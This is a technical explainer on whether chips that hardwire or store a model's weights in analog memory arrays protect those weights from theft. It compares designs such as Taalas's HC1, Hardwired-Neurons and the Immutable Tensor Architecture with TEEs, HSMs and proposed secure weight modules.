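# Hardwired and in-memory AI chips as a way to protect model weights from theft

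## What a sealed chip has to do

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful outputs. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without its developer's permission. On ordinary hardware, the weights are stored in a file that a computer loads into memory whenever it starts the model. A few newer chips instead hold one model's weights in their circuitry, either as fixed wiring and read-only memory or as electrical states in an analog memory array. Once such a chip is in service, it loads no weight file, so software on the attached computer has no file to copy. This makes the chips look attractive as a defence against theft, but whether they protect weights better than encrypted storage depends on who the thief is and what they want to steal.

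Thieves have good reason to prefer the weights to most other things a developer owns. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the policy research organisation RAND (2024), cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those figures are old now, but they show that weights are expensive to make and cheap to use. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan by which the weights combine, but RAND noted that an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

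### Weights, inference and quantization

A language model works in layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a table of weights $W$, and hands the result on to the next layer after some further arithmetic. Output number $i$ of the multiplication is

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

A table with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs holds about 16.8 million weights, and a large model contains hundreds of tables that size or bigger. Inference runs new inputs through these tables to get outputs. It doesn't change the weights, which is why building them into a chip is conceivable.

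Developers often train a model with 16 bits per weight and then quantize it to make it smaller. Quantization replaces each weight $w$ with a small whole number $q$ and a scale factor $s$ that many weights share, so that $w \approx s \cdot q$. With 4 bits, $q$ can take only 16 values. A model with a trillion weights needs two terabytes at 16 bits and about half a terabyte at 4 bits, but quantizing it loses some accuracy. Quantization therefore lets a chip that stores its own weights hold a larger model. A thief who copied every weight from such a chip would get only the quantized model, because the 16-bit original is not stored there.

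### Where the weights lie in the clear

In an ordinary data centre, the developer of a large model typically encrypts the weights file and keeps the key in a separate key management system, so a thief who copies the disk cannot read the weights. When the operator starts the service, the host (the ordinary computer that feeds the accelerator) fetches the file and the key and decrypts the weights in its main memory. It then sends them over the PCIe bus, the connection between a computer and its add-on cards, to the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory. If the model is too big for one accelerator, the host splits it across several, connected by fast links. For each token, the accelerators copy a batch of weights from that memory into small stores on the processor, do the multiplications, and fetch the next batch. The decrypted weights stay in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs,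 which may be weeks.

So the encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but not while they are in use. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding the layout of weights in graphics memory, lists who can exploit this: other customers' virtual machines on the same hardware, accelerators on the same fabric that have no part in the job, and anyone able to observe the physical bus. None of them needs to disrupt the service, and their attacks work even if the virtual machine running the model is fully trustworthy, because they bypass it.

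The standard remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that keeps data encrypted or isolated from the rest of the machine. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with contributors from RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organisations, ranks wider use of TEEs among its most important projects. It also warns that even the most advanced TEE deployments rely on dozens of components, and that an attacker who compromises any one of them can expose the weights.

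*Tessera* (2026), a design for accelerators in phones and similar devices, keeps the weights encrypted until they are close to the arithmetic. The developer encrypts the weights with a 256-bit key chosen for that model, then encrypts that key so that only one particular device can decrypt it. Inside the device, a secure enclave decrypts the model key and puts it directly into the registers of a decryption engine. That engine sits between the external memory and the accelerator and decrypts the weights as they stream past, so the external memory only ever holds ciphertext. But the readable weights still appear in the accelerator's internal memory, where a hardware firewall has to stop the host from accessing them. Every design that multiplies by ordinary stored weights has to hold them in readable form somewhere.

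### How a hardware security module uses a key

Hardware security modules (HSMs) solved a similar problem long ago. An HSM is a tamper-resistant box that holds cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. For example, a company that signs its software updates sends the HSM a short digest of each update, and the HSM computes a signature with the secret key and returns only the signature. It has no command for exporting the key. An intruder who takes over the company's servers can therefore obtain fraudulent signatures, but only until the company removes the intruder.

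*Tessera* applies the same principle to its device key. The manufacturer burns the key into one-time fuses on the die, only the secure enclave can use it, and there is no software interface to it.

Why not put a whole model in an HSM? Size is one obstacle. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, and two terabytes of weights is more than 60 billion times as much. An HSM gets by with fairly simple cryptographic circuitry, whereas a model needs an entire high-performance accelerator inside the tamper-resistant shell, with the power supply and cooling that go with it. (Size does help the defender in one respect. Through a link that hardware limits to one megabit per second, two terabytes take about 185 days to leave the building. Quantization to 4 bits cuts that to about 46.)

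The other obstacle is that a model's output can reveal its weights. Cryptographers design signature schemes so that, under well-studied assumptions, seeing many signatures gives no practical help in finding the key, but neural networks weren't designed that way. Someone who could feed the single layer above a list with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere would get back column $j$ of the table, and after 4,096 such queries would have all 16.8 million weights. A real language model is much better protected, since it stacks many layers with nonlinear steps between them and usually returns only words. Still, each answer depends on the weights and carries a little information about them. Gekker and colleagues note that decades of cryptographic research support the safety of HSM operations, while no equivalent body of work exists for AI inference.

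### The secure weight module

In 2024, RAND recommended developing HSM-like devices with an interface made for machine learning. Gekker and colleagues built on that recommendation by outlining a secure weight module, a device that would store a model's weights and do all the computing on them inside one tamper-resistant boundary. It would perform sealed inference, meaning it would accept inputs and return outputs but have no command to export the weights.

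The chip inside would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions, only the fixed operations that a transformer (the standard design for language models) needs for inference. A write-once memory would hold the weights, and a separate memory would hold inputs, intermediate values and outputs. Fixed pathways would connect the two, designed so that weight data cannot leak into the memory that outputs leave from. An independent monitor would check that the chip executes only valid operations and raise a fault otherwise. The hope is that the chip would be simple enough for formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof of its security properties. Such a proof is probably out of reach for a commercial graphics processor with billions of transistors.

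Before anyone loads weights, the module would have to prove that it is genuine and correctly configured. It would do this through attestation, which means producing cryptographic evidence that the model's owner can check remotely. With today's TEEs, the hardware vendor holds the keys behind that evidence by default, but the paper suggests that a module for the most sensitive models may need a different arrangement.

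The enclosure would have to detect intrusion and respond by erasing its secrets, a process called zeroization. It would also need shielding against attackers who measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions. FIPS 140-3, the U.S. standard for cryptographic modules, is a starting point, though it was not explicitly designed with nation-state attackers in mind.

The interface is the least settled part. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the few most likely tokens instead of full probabilities, withholding the model's reasoning traces, adding calibrated noise, and watching for suspicious query patterns. Each of these measures also has a drawback for honest users.

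Nobody has built the full module, and the paper estimates that production is several years away. It cites a 2023 book chapter for estimates, attributed to leading firms, that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. Those estimates warrant some caution because they leave out the accelerator and the interface. Also, if development started when the chapter appeared, 18 months had passed by mid-2025, yet in July 2026 the paper still describes the problem as an active area of research.

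The experts behind the agenda seem to want the module more than they expect to get it soon. They ranked it eighth in importance among 68 candidate projects, but its cost-effectiveness score was 0.03, compared with 2.29 for the highest-scoring project. The score divides importance by the effort required and by the number of teams already at work, so the low result reflects effort or crowding and doesn't mean the module has little value. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) found something similar among 53 researchers, who rated confidential computing and the management of weight keys as highly important but doubted that $10 million over two years would advance either very far. Few people answered on each topic, so this is weak evidence at most.

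A hardwired chip has one particular model's weights built into its circuitry when it is made, so it already has one part of a sealed chip, the write-once storage. A manufacturer would have to add the intrusion sensors, attestation and output limits separately.

### Three things a thief can take

"Stealing the model" covers three different losses, and a chip can prevent one of them while doing nothing about the others.

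The worst thing an attacker can get is an exact copy of the weights. Its holder can run the model on any suitable hardware, in any number of places, indefinitely, and can also change it, which prompting alone does not allow. Many of a deployed model's safeguards are in its weights, and Gekker and colleagues cite research in which training on a fairly small number of further examples removed them while the model kept its abilities.

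Losing a working device is less serious than losing a copy of the weights. The thief can ask it anything without an account or the developer's monitoring, but only as fast as that one device can answer, and cannot make a second one. If the device requires a cryptographic unlock at start-up, the thief may not be able to use it at all. However, a thief with enough skill and equipment may be able to take the device apart and extract an exact copy of the weights.

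An attacker can imitate a model without having its weights or the device. In distillation, the attacker collects the model's answers to many questions and trains another model to reproduce them. The new model resembles the original in the areas the questions covered and may be weaker elsewhere. Sealing alone cannot prevent this, because a chip has to return answers to be useful. Gekker and colleagues call distillation an open problem for many uses. An attack that recovered the true weights from the answers would differ from distillation because it would produce an exact copy.

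### Who might try

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
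| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own tools, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4, standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
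| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The budgets can overstate what an attack costs a state that already has the tools, because, as RAND warned, such a state pays only the marginal cost of using them again. Of the 38 methods of stealing weights in RAND's catalogue, eight looked infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking but much less about physical attacks and side channels, which matter most for a chip with the weights inside it. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet fully protect weights against OC5.

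When judging a chip, whether the attacker has physical possession of it matters at least as much as the attacker's budget. Four types of attacker cover most cases.

The remote intruder attacks over the network and can gain, at most, complete control of the host. This attacker can belong to any class from OC1 upwards, and can send inputs to the chip and read its outputs but never touches the hardware.

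The insider works for the developer, the data centre or a supplier, and has legitimate access to the original weight file, the chip's design data or the server room. RAND puts insiders in OC3 despite their small budgets, because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate.

A thief with the hardware has stolen or bought a device and can take their time opening it with commercial equipment and perhaps an OC3 budget. A state laboratory with the same device also has an OC4 or OC5 budget, specialist staff, and instruments that most thieves could neither buy nor operate.

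### What an assessor has to find out

Strong security in one part of a system does not make up for a weakness in another. RAND gives the example of a system with otherwise comprehensive security but a second, less protected copy of the weights elsewhere, which a thief would steal instead. Anyone evaluating a chip that holds its own weights therefore has to answer five questions, and each answer may differ depending on whether the attacker is a remote intruder or a state laboratory.

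1. Can someone read the weights from the chip? Readout may work by physical imaging of the circuitry or through electrical access to the memory, and what counts is its cost for a complete and usable copy.
2. Do the weights leak while the chip runs? Power use, electromagnetic emission and timing are all side channels, and the outputs themselves carry information.
3. Where else do the weights exist? Somebody trained the model, and somebody prepared its weights for the chip. Each of them had a file.
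4. Can the owner erase the weights? An HSM can wipe its keys in an instant when it detects tampering. Fixed wiring has no erase command.
5. Can the owner replace them? A server loads a corrected or improved model from a new file, while a hardwired chip needs a re-spin, a newly manufactured version with the new weights in it.

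## Digital chips that hold a model's weights in their wiring

A hardwired chip has to be revised and manufactured again for every new model because its weights are physical features, such as whether a transistor is present or where a wire runs. Manufacturers have made read-only memory this way for decades. Applying the idea to language models is recent, and the three published designs are at very different stages. Taalas, a Canadian startup, has a working chip, a Chinese research group has a detailed computer layout, and the third design consists mostly of estimates.

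### How a mask ROM stores a bit

A mask ROM is a grid of row and column wires. At each crossing, the manufacturer either makes a transistor or leaves it out. The transistor acts as a switch between the column wire and ground. To read a row, the memory charges every column wire and then raises the voltage on the row wire. The transistors along that row switch on and drain their columns, while the other columns keep their charge. Amplifiers at the ends of the columns detect which ones drained. If a transistor stands for 1, a row with transistors at the first and last of its four crossings reads as 1001, which is binary for 9.

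*Two dies in one package* (2021), a teardown of a vintage ROM, has close-up photographs of such a grid. Vertical metal stripes cross faint horizontal stripes of doped silicon, with a layer of oxide between them. Where the oxide is thin, the metal is close enough to the silicon to form a transistor, which shows up as an oval bubble and stands for a 1. Everywhere else the oxide is too thick for the metal to have any effect. The manufacturer made these layers by shining light through patterned masks, which give mask ROM its name, and then treating the wafer with chemicals.

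Instead of leaving out transistors, a manufacturer can put one at every crossing and store the data by including or omitting contacts, the tiny vertical plugs of metal that connect transistors to their columns. It can also store the data higher up, in the presence or absence of pieces of wire. The memory reads the same with all three methods, but they differ in how much of the chip has to change when the data changes. Factories build chips from the silicon upwards, so if the data is only in the upper wiring, every layer beneath it can stay the same.

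A mask ROM keeps its contents without power and has no circuitry for writing. Its physical pattern directly represents the data, so the contents are unencrypted unless a designer scrambles them beforehand and adds a step to unscramble them when they are read.

### Multiplying by a number that never changes

A ROM replaces only the memory, so the chip still has to read each weight and send it to a multiplier. But if a weight never changes, the designer can also simplify the multiplier, and in the extreme case the chip needs no separate memory.

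An ordinary binary multiplier does long multiplication. For each bit of the weight, it adds either a shifted copy of the input or nothing. Since any bit might be 1, it needs enough adders for all of them. A designer who knows the weight in advance can leave out the adders for the bits that are 0. Shifting the input one place to the left, which doubles it, requires no logic gates, because the designer can simply connect each wire one position further along.

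Multiplying an input $x$ by a weight of 7 takes two additions if the chip computes $4x + 2x + x$, but only one subtraction if it computes $8x - x$. The chip gets $8x$ without an adder because shifting a binary number three places to the left multiplies it by 8. Writing 7 as 8 − 1 is an example of canonical signed digit form, in which each digit may be 1, 0 or −1. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) uses the same example and cites an average saving of 30 to 40% of the adders. A weight of 8 needs only shifted wires, and a weight of 0 needs no circuit.

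The finished circuit multiplies its input by 7 using shifted wires and a subtractor, without storing the 7 anywhere. Software therefore has no address from which to read the weight, but someone who could see the circuit could work it out.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, put a multiplier for one fixed 4-bit weight at 42.5 transistors on average, about a sixth of the number in a general 4-bit multiplier. But a chip built from fixed multipliers needs a separate one for every weight, whereas an ordinary accelerator reuses each of its multipliers for billions of weights. Including the adders that sum the products, Liu and colleagues estimate more than 200 transistors per weight. A model with 120 billion weights would then need 176,000 mm² of silicon on a 5 nm process, roughly four times the area of the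 largest square that fits on a standard 300 mm wafer. A lithography machine can print only a small part of that area with one set of masks, so the model would have to be split across more than 200 different chips, each with its own mask set.

Anyone who wants to hardwire a large model has to get round this, and the published designs go about it quite differently.

### Taalas's HC1

Taalas announced its first chip, the HC1, in February 2026. It runs one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights and which Meta released openly in 2024. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the chip has an area of 815 mm² and about 53 billion transistors, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it on a 6 nm process. It comes on a card that plugs into an ordinary server's PCIe slot and, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*, draws about 200 watts.

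Llama's 8 billion weights would take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so Taalas quantized them heavily to make them fit. Its chief executive, Bajic, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip uses a custom 3-bit format and some 6-bit weights, which puts the total between 3 and 6 gigabytes. He concedes that this makes the answers somewhat worse than those of the same model on a graphics processor, but doesn't say by how much.

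In an interview with The Next Platform (2026), Bajic said the chip has a "mask ROM recall fabric" that holds the weights and ordinary SRAM (fast, rewritable memory) for everything that has to change. Much of that SRAM holds the KV cache. For each token it reads, a transformer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and stores them in this cache. In a step called attention, it compares each later token's query, a third such list, with the stored keys to determine how much of each value to use. The keys and values depend on what the user typed, so the manufacturer can't build them into the chip in advance.

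The SRAM can also hold low-rank adapters (LoRAs), which adjust a model without touching its main weights. Where a layer would normally compute $Wx$, a model with an adapter computes

$$y = Wx + B(Ax)$$

Here $W$ stays fixed in the ROM, and $A$ and $B$ are two thin tables that the operator can change. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has a rank of 16, then $A$ and $B$ together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Adapters let an operator specialise a chip after manufacture. But the operator loads them from a file, so hardwiring the main weights does not protect the adapters.

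Bajic told The Next Platform that the ROM can store four bits and do the associated multiplication "with a single transistor". Taalas wasn't disclosing the details, so any explanation of how this works is a guess. A transistor that is either present or absent stores one bit. Storing four bits takes 16 options, which the manufacturer could provide by connecting the transistor to one of 16 wires. If those wires already carried the input multiplied by each of the 16 possible weights, that connection would both store the weight and do the multiplication. Four bits doesn't match HC1's mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, so Bajic may have been describing the next generation.

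The transistor count makes a trick like this plausible. The chip has 53 billion transistors for 8 billion weights, or about 6.6 per weight, including those used for SRAM and all other circuitry. Giving each weight its own fixed multiplier, at 42.5 transistors each, would need 340 billion. So Taalas either has a much denser scheme or shares each multiplier among many weights, as an ordinary accelerator does.

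Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* (2026) reports that Taalas changes only two metal layers to switch to another model, and gets from a new model to a finished chip in about two months. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) puts the total number of layers at more than 100. These figures come from the company. If they are right, HC1 stores its weights in connections, because the transistors lie below the metal and stay the same from one model to the next.

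#### What outsiders have checked

Taalas claims that HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, costs a twentieth as much to build as existing systems and uses a tenth of the power. For the same model, heise online lists about 230 tokens per second for Nvidia's H200, based on Nvidia's data, and 1,936 for Cerebras, the fastest competitor, as measured by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

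The speed claim has some outside support. Taalas put a chatbot online, and heise online got almost 16,000 tokens per second from it. The software developer Willison (2026) also tried it and wrote in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that it was so fast that a video would have looked like a screenshot. But nobody can check power consumption or building costs by using an online chatbot. In early 2026, heise online and AI Central pointed out that the benchmarks were Taalas's own and that nobody had yet published independent ones. The comparison with graphics processors also favours HC1 somewhat, because running a model at 3 bits is easier than running it at the higher precision that heise online says was used in the graphics-processor benchmarks.

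Bajic doesn't list security among the advantages, and HC1 would be a poor test of it. Anyone can download a better version of Llama 3.1 8B from Meta than the one in the chip, so nobody has a reason to extract the chip's version. Bajic writes that Taalas chose the model partly because its openness kept the logistics simple. Taalas could use Meta's public release, whereas a developer with secret weights would first have to give them to a chip company.

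#### The second generation and AMD's purchase

In February 2026, Bajic announced plans for two more models. A medium-sized reasoning model, still on the first-generation platform, was due in Taalas's labs in the spring. A frontier model would follow on a second platform, HC2, with standard 4-bit floating-point weights and deployment planned for the winter. He told The Next Platform that a next-generation chip could hold up to 20 billion weights and that even models with trillions would need only "few tens of chips". That slightly understates the number, since at 20 billion weights per chip, a model with one trillion weights would take 50 chips and one with two trillion would take 100.

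In August, SiliconANGLE described HC2 as a chip for models of about 20 billion parameters (weights). Bajic's figure was for a single chip, so it isn't a limit on the size of the model.

AMD (2026), the American chip designer, announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas. It completed the purchase on 17 November, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). AMD's quarterly report lists a price of about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, including up to about $1.4 billion that AMD will pay only if certain conditions are met. AMD intends to add Taalas's technology to its accelerator roadmap and to build systems that combine it with its Instinct graphics processors. It has not said which products will use the technology or when they will go on sale, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026).

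The purchase makes it more likely that hardwired chips will reach data centres in large numbers. It may also affect where the weights are exposed. If a future system splits one model between hardwired chips and Instinct processors, the weights used by the Instinct processors will still have to be stored in a file.

### The Hardwired-Neurons design

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, wanted to hardwire a much larger model. They chose OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion weights that is already quantized to 4 bits. They avoided the 176,000 mm² of fixed multipliers by doing the arithmetic in a different order.

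In a typical table of this model, each output number is a sum of 2,880 products, one for each input. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, though, so on average 180 inputs share the same weight. It is wasteful to multiply each of them by that weight separately and then add up the results. The circuit can add the inputs first and multiply once:

$$y = \sum_{j} w_j\,x_j = \sum_{v} v \Bigl(\sum_{j\,:\,w_j = v} x_j\Bigr)$$

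where $v$ runs through the 16 possible weight values. Each output number has its own block of circuitry, which Liu and colleagues call a hardwired neuron, with one region for each weight value. The calculation then goes as follows.

1. Metal wires carry each input to the region that belongs to its weight.
2. The inputs arrive one bit at a time, lowest bit first, and each region counts how many of its wires carry a 1.
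3. Each region multiplies its count by its one fixed value.
4. A small set of adders sums the 16 products. The results for successive bits then count once, twice, four times and so on, according to their place.

A small example shows that this gives the right answer. If the inputs are 5, 2, 6 and 1 and their weights are 3, 2, 3 and 2, ordinary multiplication gives 15 + 4 + 18 + 2 = 39. In the hardwired neuron, the inputs 5 and 6 (101 and 110 in binary) go to the region for weight 3, and the inputs 2 and 1 (010 and 001) go to the region for weight 2. In the lowest bit, each region counts one 1, so the sum is 3 + 2 = 5. The middle bit also gives 5, which is multiplied by 2. In the highest bit, the region for 3 counts two 1s and the region for 2 counts none, which gives 6, and this is multiplied by 4. The total is 5 + 10 + 24 = 39.

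The neuron has 2,880 inputs and does 16 small multiplications per bit, whereas a conventional design would have 2,880 multipliers. Its counting circuits are simple because each wire carries only one bit at a time.

Each weight's value is determined by where a wire ends, so a wire that ends in the region for 3 gives a weight of 3. Chip designers number metal layers upwards from the silicon, and in this design all the wire endpoints are set in layers M8 to M11. Everything from M7 down, including every transistor, is identical on all the chips. Liu and colleagues compare this to the sea-of-gates chips of the 1990s, which factories made in advance and customised later with wiring. Using the upper layers also saves a great deal of money on masks, because the wires there are coarse enough for an older, cheaper printing process.

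The neurons are identical, but the number of inputs that will belong to each region isn't known in advance. One output might have 400 weights of a certain value and the next only 50. So the designers divided the counting circuitry into slices with 32 inputs each and let the upper wiring assign slices to regions. Each neuron has 106 slices. The 2,880 inputs would fill exactly 90 of them, and the other 16 are there because each region may leave one slice partly empty.

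Liu and colleagues compared several ways of laying out a table with 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs. Separate fixed multipliers took up 14.3 times the area of the SRAM needed to store the same weights. The hardwired neurons took up 0.95 times that area, and they do the arithmetic as well as hold the weights.

The whole model needs 16 chips of about 827 mm² each, or 13,232 mm² in total. Hardwired neurons cover 69% of each chip, and most of the rest is SRAM for the KV cache, attention circuitry and connections to the other chips. The model is a mixture of experts: each layer contains 128 alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only four of them for each token. Each chip holds eight experts from every layer and a share of the other tables, so a thief with a single chip would have only a fraction of the model.

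The embedding tables, which turn each token into the list of numbers that the first layer works on, aren't hardwired. They sit in high-bandwidth memory next to each chip, along with any part of the KV cache that doesn't fit in the SRAM. Somebody has to load the tables, so even this design needs some weight files. The tables are useless without the other layers, but an assessor should still count them as weights outside the wiring.

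The chip is a simulated design that nobody has fabricated. Liu and colleagues wrote the circuits in a hardware description language and used commercial tools to place and wire them for a 5 nm process. The layout passed the standard checks that it follows the factory's rules and matches the intended circuit, and its timing was good enough to run at 1 GHz. They then simulated how the 16 chips would work together. This is much stronger evidence that the design is feasible than an area estimate would be, because the wiring is the part most likely to fail and the tools routed it without congestion. It doesn't show that a real chip would work, or how many chips would be free of defects.

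Their speed comparison probably overstates the advantage over Nvidia's H100 by a good deal. They report 249,960 tokens per second, 5,555 times as many as the H100, which implies that the H100 managed only about 45. The simulated system reaches its total by working on up to 216 conversations at once. An H100 can also serve many users together, and 45 tokens per second looks more like its speed for one of them.

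### The Immutable Tensor Architecture

Li, a computer scientist at Oklahoma Christian University, published a chip design for laptops and other consumer devices in November 2025. The chip would use an older 28 nm process and contain no rewritable memory. Li hardwires the linear layers, which multiply their inputs by large tables of weights, using the shift-and-add circuits described above. The design rounds weights close enough to zero down to exactly zero so that they need no circuits, and Li expects this to apply to 15 to 25% of the weights.

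The host handles everything else. It turns the text into tokens, looks up their embeddings, stores the KV cache, computes attention and picks each next token. Each token therefore requires one round trip between chip and host per layer. In a model like Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the chip sends the host 16 kilobytes of keys and values per layer and gets 8 kilobytes of attention results back. Including another 64 kilobytes for the final scores, Li calculates a total of 832 kilobytes per token.

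That sum leaves out the queries, which the host needs to compute attention. They add 8 kilobytes per layer, bringing the total to 1,088 kilobytes. An ordinary USB or PCIe connection can handle that easily. The host's speed is a more serious limit. Li expects attention to limit the system to 10 or 20 tokens per second on a typical laptop processor.

The split weakens security because some of the weights stay on the host. The host needs the embedding table, and presumably also holds the table that processes the results of attention in Llama models, since Li's list of hardwired tables omits it. The host also receives intermediate values from every layer of the model, which would give an intruder far more information than the finished words would.

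#### The area estimate

Li calculates the chip's area by treating each weight as four bits of ROM at 0.12 µm² per bit, then multiplying by 1.4 for wiring and adding 15% for control circuits. The results for two models follow.

| Step | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion weights | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bits alone | 528 mm² | 3,360 mm² |
| With wiring | 739 mm² | 4,704 mm² |
| With wiring and control | 850 mm² | 5,410 mm² |
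| Area that Li reports | 520 mm² | 3,680 mm² |

For the smaller model, the sum is 850 mm², but Li reports 520 mm² and attributes the difference to "optimized synthesis" without further explanation. Without any wiring or control circuits, the bits would still need 528 mm², so the synthesis software would have had to shrink the bits themselves to reach the reported figure.

Li also gives a more cautious estimate of 7,885 mm² for the larger model, spread over 18 chips, in which wiring multiplies the area by 3 instead of 1.4. But that estimate appears to start from the already reduced 3,680 mm². Applying the same factor to the original sum gives about 11,600 mm².

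A bigger problem is that the area calculation allows each weight the space of four ROM bits, while the design gives each weight its own arithmetic circuit, which Li counts as 243 logic gates. A ROM bit takes about one transistor and a simple gate takes several, so the circuit needs far more space than the calculation allows. As a rough check, the estimate by Liu and colleagues for separate fixed multipliers, scaled down from 120 billion weights to 1.1 billion, comes to about 1,600 mm² on a 5 nm process, and transistors on Li's 28 nm process are many times larger. A 520 mm² chip might be able to store TinyLlama's weights as ROM, but it could hardly contain a multiplier for each one.

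#### The prototype

Li also tried the idea on an FPGA, a chip whose logic circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. In a test with 64 multiplications in parallel, the hardwired version used 788 of the FPGA's basic logic blocks and the general version used 1,425, so fixing the weights made each multiplier smaller by a factor of 1.81.

The second test was a complete but tiny neural network with 16,384 weights. The conventional version took up 21% of the FPGA. The hardwired version needed 15 times as many logic blocks, more than three times what the FPGA had, so it didn't fit. This is probably because the conventional version can reuse the same multipliers, which is also why hardwiring generally needs so much more circuitry.

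Li takes this as confirmation that the design needs a custom chip. That may be right, but the result also suggests that the chip would have to be much larger than Li estimates. Li puts the logic needed for TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, at about 16 times what this FPGA has. The test network already needed more than three times the FPGA's logic, and TinyLlama has about 67,000 times as many weights as that network.

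Li is the only one of the three designs' inventors to present the design mainly as a way to protect weights as well as save energy, and claims that extracting the weights would cost an attacker more than $50,000. That claim doesn't depend directly on the area estimate, but it is about a chip that nobody has built and that would probably look quite different if somebody did. Li also suggests a hybrid that hardwires only the feed-forward layers and keeps the tables for queries, keys and values in rewritable memory. The owner could then update 30 to 40% of the weights, but would have to load those weights from outside the chip.

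### Chips that fix the architecture and load the weights

Some other AI chips sound similar but leave the weights in a file. Etched, an American startup, designed a chip called Sohu that runs only transformers. Liu and colleagues describe it as building the transformer's dataflow into the hardware, so the order of the operations is fixed but the weights remain ordinary data. The same chip can therefore run different transformers. The operator has to supply the weights at startup, as with a graphics processor, so a thief who controls the host at that moment has the same opportunity to steal them.

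Chips from Groq and Cerebras also keep the weights close to the arithmetic by loading them into SRAM on the chip. The Cerebras chip is as large as a whole wafer and has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, according to AI Central. With the weights on the chip, an attacker who taps the connection to external memory while the model is running would find much less. However, SRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so the host must send the weights again after every restart.

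Product descriptions can be unclear about this difference, since "model-specific" or "transformer in silicon" could refer to either kind of chip. A buyer can find out which kind it is by asking whether the chip could run a retrained version of the same model without the manufacturer having to make a new version of the chip. If it could, the chip loads its main weights from a file, and the owner still has to protect that file.

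## Analog memory arrays that compute with stored weights

Analog in-memory chips fall between hardwired chips and chips that load their weights from a file. They multiply inside the memory arrays that store the model's weights, and most keep the weights there even without power. But the owner programs the memory cells electrically after manufacture and can reprogram them later, so switching to a new model doesn't require manufacturing a new chip. Programming the cells requires circuitry that writes the weights, and the same circuitry can usually read them.

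### How an array multiplies

Engineers call this kind of array a crossbar. Like a mask ROM, it is a grid of row and column wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell conducts electricity to an adjustable degree, and its conductance represents a weight. The chip turns the inputs into voltages and applies one to each row. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage on its row. All the cells in a column feed the same wire, so their currents add up without any further circuitry:

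$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij}\,V_i$$

Here $V_i$ is the voltage on row $i$, $G_{ij}$ is the conductance of the cell where row $i$ meets column $j$, and $I_j$ is the current that leaves column $j$.

Suppose row 1 receives 0.2 volts and row 2 receives 0.1 volts. The two cells in column 1 have conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens, and the two in column 2 have 30 and 5. Column 1 then delivers 10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.1 = 4 microamps, and column 2 delivers 30 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 6.5 microamps. The array does all four multiplications and both additions at once, without moving any weight out of its cell.

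An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of each column turns the current back into a number. Conductance can't be negative, so designers often represent a weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells. Arrays with 512 rows and 512 columns are typical. A table with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs at least 64 of them, and digital circuits add up their partial results.

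Some of the model stays outside the arrays. Attention runs on digital circuits because its keys and values keep changing. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) simulated analog chips running models of up to 14 billion weights, and also kept each model's input and output layers digital. The weights in those layers need separate protection, as do the embedding tables in the Hardwired-Neurons design.

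### What the cells are made of

Phase-change memory (PCM) uses a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass, and heating pulses set how much of the cell is in each state. Resistive memory (ReRAM) forms a thin conductive path through an insulating oxide. Flash traps electrons inside a transistor, which changes how easily the transistor conducts. SRAM stores ordinary bits, and its analog version uses capacitors to add up electric charge instead of currents.

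| Memory | Weights survive power-off? | Rewriting and erasing | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCM | Yes, with drift | The owner can reprogram the cells electrically | About 4 bits after a day, in simulation |
| ReRAM | Yes, with drift | The owner can reprogram the cells electrically | About 4 bits after a day, in simulation |
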